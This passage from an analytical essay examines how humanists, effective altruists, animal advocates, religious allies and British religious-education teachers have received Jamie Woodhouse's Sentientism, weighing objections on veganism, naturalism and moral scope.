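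Woodhouse replied that he would gladly change his tactics, but that without a good counter-argument he would not let the difficulty of persuading people undermine the philosophy. His reply is a fair defence of the philosophy but a weaker one of the article's title, because whether humanists should "upgrade" now depends partly on how much public understanding they would lose. Another member doubted that anyone wants to change what they believe. Woodhouse answered that moral attitudes had improved a great deal within a few decades, and that new generations learn quickly.

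Another objection is that Sentientism is redundant. The Association of Black Humanists invited Woodhouse to speak online on 23 May 2020 (Sentientism, 2020). The event description, *Does Humanism need an upgrade?*, included the argument that humanists already care about other animals, so a second label would only confuse people and damage a progressive movement. It also included the sentientist reply that the word "humanism" gives people an excuse not to live up to their own values.

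Woodhouse reports in The Humanist that in a 2019 show of hands among about a thousand British humanists, roughly 40% said they were vegan or vegetarian. That is far above the rate in the general population, which suggests that humanism already attracts people who care about animals or encourages people to care about them. But most were neither, and the vegetarians presumably still ate eggs or dairy. Woodhouse asks humanist organisations to serve only plant-based food, and says several communities had begun to do so through a programme called Green Sunday.

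Some well-known atheists and humanists have gone further than inviting him to speak. In a personal endorsement in 2021, Nugent adapted an argument from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose for a society if they didn't know their own place in it. Nugent added that they shouldn't know their species either. He had doubts about the word "sentientism" but thought the philosophy strong enough to promote while people discussed the name. The campaigner Peter Tatchell, also speaking for himself, predicted on Woodhouse's podcast that "humanism will evolve into sentientism".

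A reader of Nugent's post objected that sentience is a fact and not a value, so it is very hard to get from one to the other, and that Woodhouse's answers on the subject had been "thin". Woodhouse gave a fuller answer in his later interview with Park, saying that universal compassion "can just be a choice" and that Sentientism is neutral on whether objective moral truths exist. He then argued that most people already care about other humans, pets and some wild animals, so to be consistent they should extend that care to every being that can suffer. Woodhouse thus accepts that evidence alone doesn't produce the moral commitment. His appeal to consistency should persuade people who care about others because they can suffer, but someone who cares about others because they are family or fellow citizens could reject it without contradicting themselves.

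Central London Humanists (2023) hosted Woodhouse on 20 April that year for a talk called "Is Sentientism the Future of Humanism?". The snack bar was vegan and its profits went to an animal charity, but the organisers noted that speakers' views were not necessarily the group's. The group's podcast, Humanism Now, is better evidence of what its members thought. Later in 2023, three panellists discussed an interview with Woodhouse in the episode *Jamie Woodhouse on Sentientism plus Humanist Approaches to Asylum Policy*.

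Alavari Jeevathol, a co-host who was becoming vegan, called himself both a humanist and a sentientist, but he rejected the idea that all humanists must be vegan because humanism has no doctrine to enforce. He also denied that humanism treats humans as the summit of creation. He said humanists start from human values because people can only see the world from a human perspective. Audrey Simmons of the Association of Black Humanists was open to veganism but said Woodhouse was asking for much more, because whole economies and ways of life would have to change, which would take generations.

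The host, James Hodgson, thought the biggest challenge was the view that people have limited time and energy and should solve human problems first. Jeevathol replied that people can work on several problems at once, and that overcoming prejudice against foreigners and against farm animals draws on the same psychological abilities. Hodgson suspected that future generations would find today's treatment of animals barbaric.

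In 2025 Woodhouse ran sessions for two Humanists UK networks, one of school speakers and one of volunteers who take part in dialogue with religious groups. He called the sessions "very productive" in Sentientism's mid-2025 update. Humanists UK gave him access to people who represent humanism in public, but the sessions don't commit them or the organisation to Sentientism.

### Effective altruists

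In a forum post, *Does EA need an underlying philosophy?*, Woodhouse asked effective altruists whether promoting Sentientism might be a useful project for them. He thought Sentientism and effective altruism had much in common, since both rely on evidence and reason and many effective altruists care about animals. The post has a score of 8 and six comments, including his own replies. Some readers voted it down without explanation, and he asked them why.

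One commenter, Alasdair, said the title showed a lack of basic understanding of effective altruism. Another, Aidan, argued that effective altruism is a question about how to do the most good, not an ideology, so nobody should have to accept a particular ethics before taking part.

Aidan agreed with nearly everything in Sentientism but didn't think it added much to ethical debate. Sentientism treats conscious experience as the source of moral value, but it doesn't settle whether duties can outweigh good consequences, whether future welfare counts for less than present welfare, or what to do when unsure which moral theory is right. The answers can change which causes effective altruists fund, so two sentientists could disagree about whether to spend money on malaria nets, hen welfare or the distant future.

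Woodhouse replied that he meant Sentientism only as a shared baseline, which effective altruists might find obvious but billions of other people do not accept. He argued that many of the problems effective altruists work on get worse when people act without evidence or broad compassion. He was open-minded about how closely to link Sentientism with effective altruism, and noted that religious effective altruists and those who think only humans count would probably disagree with him.

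That last point supports Aidan's objection, because adopting Sentientism would alienate people who already do the same practical work. The "baseline" reply is stronger, but it makes Sentientism one possible project among many. An effective altruist would then want to know how many people a campaign could persuade, what those people would do differently and how much the campaign would cost. Woodhouse offered no estimates in the thread.

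### Animal advocates and religious allies

Animal advocates already accept much of Sentientism's ethics, so they are more likely to find its naturalism new. Woodhouse has introduced the worldview at Vegan Camp Out and in an online talk for London Vegans. In 2025, at the AI, Animals and Digital Minds conference, he also ran a workshop on why humans and AI systems need good ways of forming beliefs and a broad moral scope.

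He gives advocates practical reasons to care about evidence. In spring 2023 he re-released a discussion of conspiracy theories and misinformation in the vegan movement, and wrote on Telegram that veganism should have nothing to do with them "except countering them". He also told Park that some activists had become so cynical that they had lost compassion for humans, and that he wanted to remind them that humans are sentient too.

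Requiring naturalism could shut out religious people who care about animals. Woodhouse replies in the FAQ on Sentientism.info that sentientists welcome broad compassion whatever motivates it, and he points to the Animal Interfaith Alliance for examples. He still thinks naturalism is a firmer basis for ethics than faith.

The Methodist theologian David Clough, a professor at the University of Aberdeen, argued for cooperation in Sentientism's *Religious people and atheists should team up to help animals*. He accepts that people have used Christianity to justify cruelty, but he thinks the wish to exploit animals comes first and people then justify it with whatever ideology is dominant, religious or secular. He said he had told Peter Singer that asking Christians to give up the Bible first wouldn't make them kinder to animals, and that it would be better to show people how their existing commitments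 could lead them to treat animals differently.

Woodhouse partly agreed, saying that the lack of a Christian worldview had not led humanist and atheist communities to the kind of animal ethics he and Clough share. This concession means that giving up religion isn't enough to make people care about animals. He can still argue that naturalism justifies compassion better than faith does, but that doesn't make naturalism the best way to persuade a Methodist congregation.

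Clough disagrees with Sentientism about God and about the limits of moral concern. He thinks people can wrong a river by polluting it or a mountain by mining it, even though neither is sentient. He and Sentientists can still cooperate on his main practical proposal, that institutions should serve plant-based meals by default and let diners ask for something else. He said studies had found that this reduces consumption of animal products by about 80%.

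Woodhouse's recent outreach allows for this approach. His talk for London Vegans covered how other worldviews can lead to veganism. He planned to end a workshop at an animal law conference in June 2026 by explaining how almost any worldview, religious or not, can become more favourable to sentient beings (Woodhouse, 2026, *Why Worldviews Matter (For The Future of Sentientity)*). Participants could adopt Sentientism or refine the worldview they already had.

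### Must a sentientist be vegan?

Woodhouse thinks farming animals for food conflicts with Sentientism, which rules out needless harm. He says most people can live well on plants, so this farming harms and kills animals needlessly. He allows exceptions where people need animal products to survive.

Park challenged this by suggesting that everyone might simply eat fewer animal products. Woodhouse agreed that less was better than more, but said that any reason to cut down was also a reason to stop. She also raised the argument that many farm animals would never have lived if people hadn't bred them for food. He replied that the same reasoning would justify farming human babies. When she asked what he would do if science showed that humans needed animal products to be healthy, he admitted that he did not know, though he thought this almost inconceivable.

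Whether Sentientism requires veganism depends on what counts as needless harm and on facts about nutrition, farming and which animals can feel. For example, someone who accepts Sentientism but has good evidence that oysters feel nothing would have no sentientist reason to avoid eating them.

Woodhouse supports meat grown from cells as long as making it harms no animals, because it would help people who find it hard to change their diet. On Humanism Now he called waiting for it a "cop-out", since people can already eat plants. He also worried about "ethical bypassing", in which society stops a harmful practice because a substitute is convenient, without confronting why it was wrong.

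### Schools and teachers

Woodhouse works mainly with teachers of religious education, which increasingly covers non-religious worldviews in British schools. Sentientism (2024) reprinted an article he wrote for the newsletter of AREIAC, an association of religious education inspectors, advisers and consultants. He offered in the article to help schools and local advisory councils as a volunteer. He has also registered as a speaker with RE Hubs, through which schools send him requests.

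By mid-2025 he had spoken to teacher networks in places including Gateshead, Wiltshire, South Wales and east London. He was also due to present Sentientism that July to WASACRE, a body concerned with religious education in Wales. His sessions with pupils covered a wide range of subjects:

- an assembly for 10-year-olds, with a puppy called Luna
- a session on death for 12-year-olds
- a session for 14- to 16-year-olds on how sentientists think about euthanasia
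- two workshops on the ethics of treating other animals, for 17-year-olds

In autumn 2025 he planned a workshop for trainee teachers at University College London. By March 2026 he had also worked on teacher training at the University of Worcester and joined panels for AREIAC and the Harris Federation, which runs a group of schools.

Most reports of how teachers responded come from Woodhouse. He says he has worked with hundreds of them, that some have brought Sentientism's themes into their classrooms, and that he received "lovely feedback" at a Church of England conference for religious education teachers. Sentientism rejects faith as a basis for belief, but religious education teachers introduce pupils to many worldviews they don't share. The invitation therefore mainly shows that the organisers thought Sentientism was worth discussing, not that they endorsed it.

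Teaching materials by other people are stronger evidence of interest, because they can reach classrooms that Woodhouse never visits. In Sentientism's *Sentientist Education*, he welcomed a resource on non-religious worldviews that covers Sentientism, and he has told teachers that a resource from the publisher RE Today mentions it. In 2025 VinE (Veganism in Education) launched a pack for religious education teachers called "Understanding Veganism as a Worldview". Heather Marshall, who trains teachers at Edge Hill University, wrote the pack and appeared with VinE's founder, Michelle St. John, in Sentientism's *Teaching Compassion*. The pack is about veganism, which pupils can connect with religious beliefs as easily as with Sentientism.

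In an article for the teachers' website RE:ONLINE, Woodhouse (2026) argued that Sentientism gives pupils a way into philosophy and science, because even young children enjoy asking how they can know what is true and whom they should care about. He suggested teaching about Al-Ma'arri, a blind Arab poet who, about a thousand years ago, questioned religion and defended what would now be called veganism. He also named Greta Thunberg, Billie Eilish, Peter Singer and Joaquin Phoenix as "modern sentientist thinkers", without saying whether any of them uses the label. Teachers using these examples would first need to check what each person has said about evidence and faith, since caring about animals is only half of the worldview.
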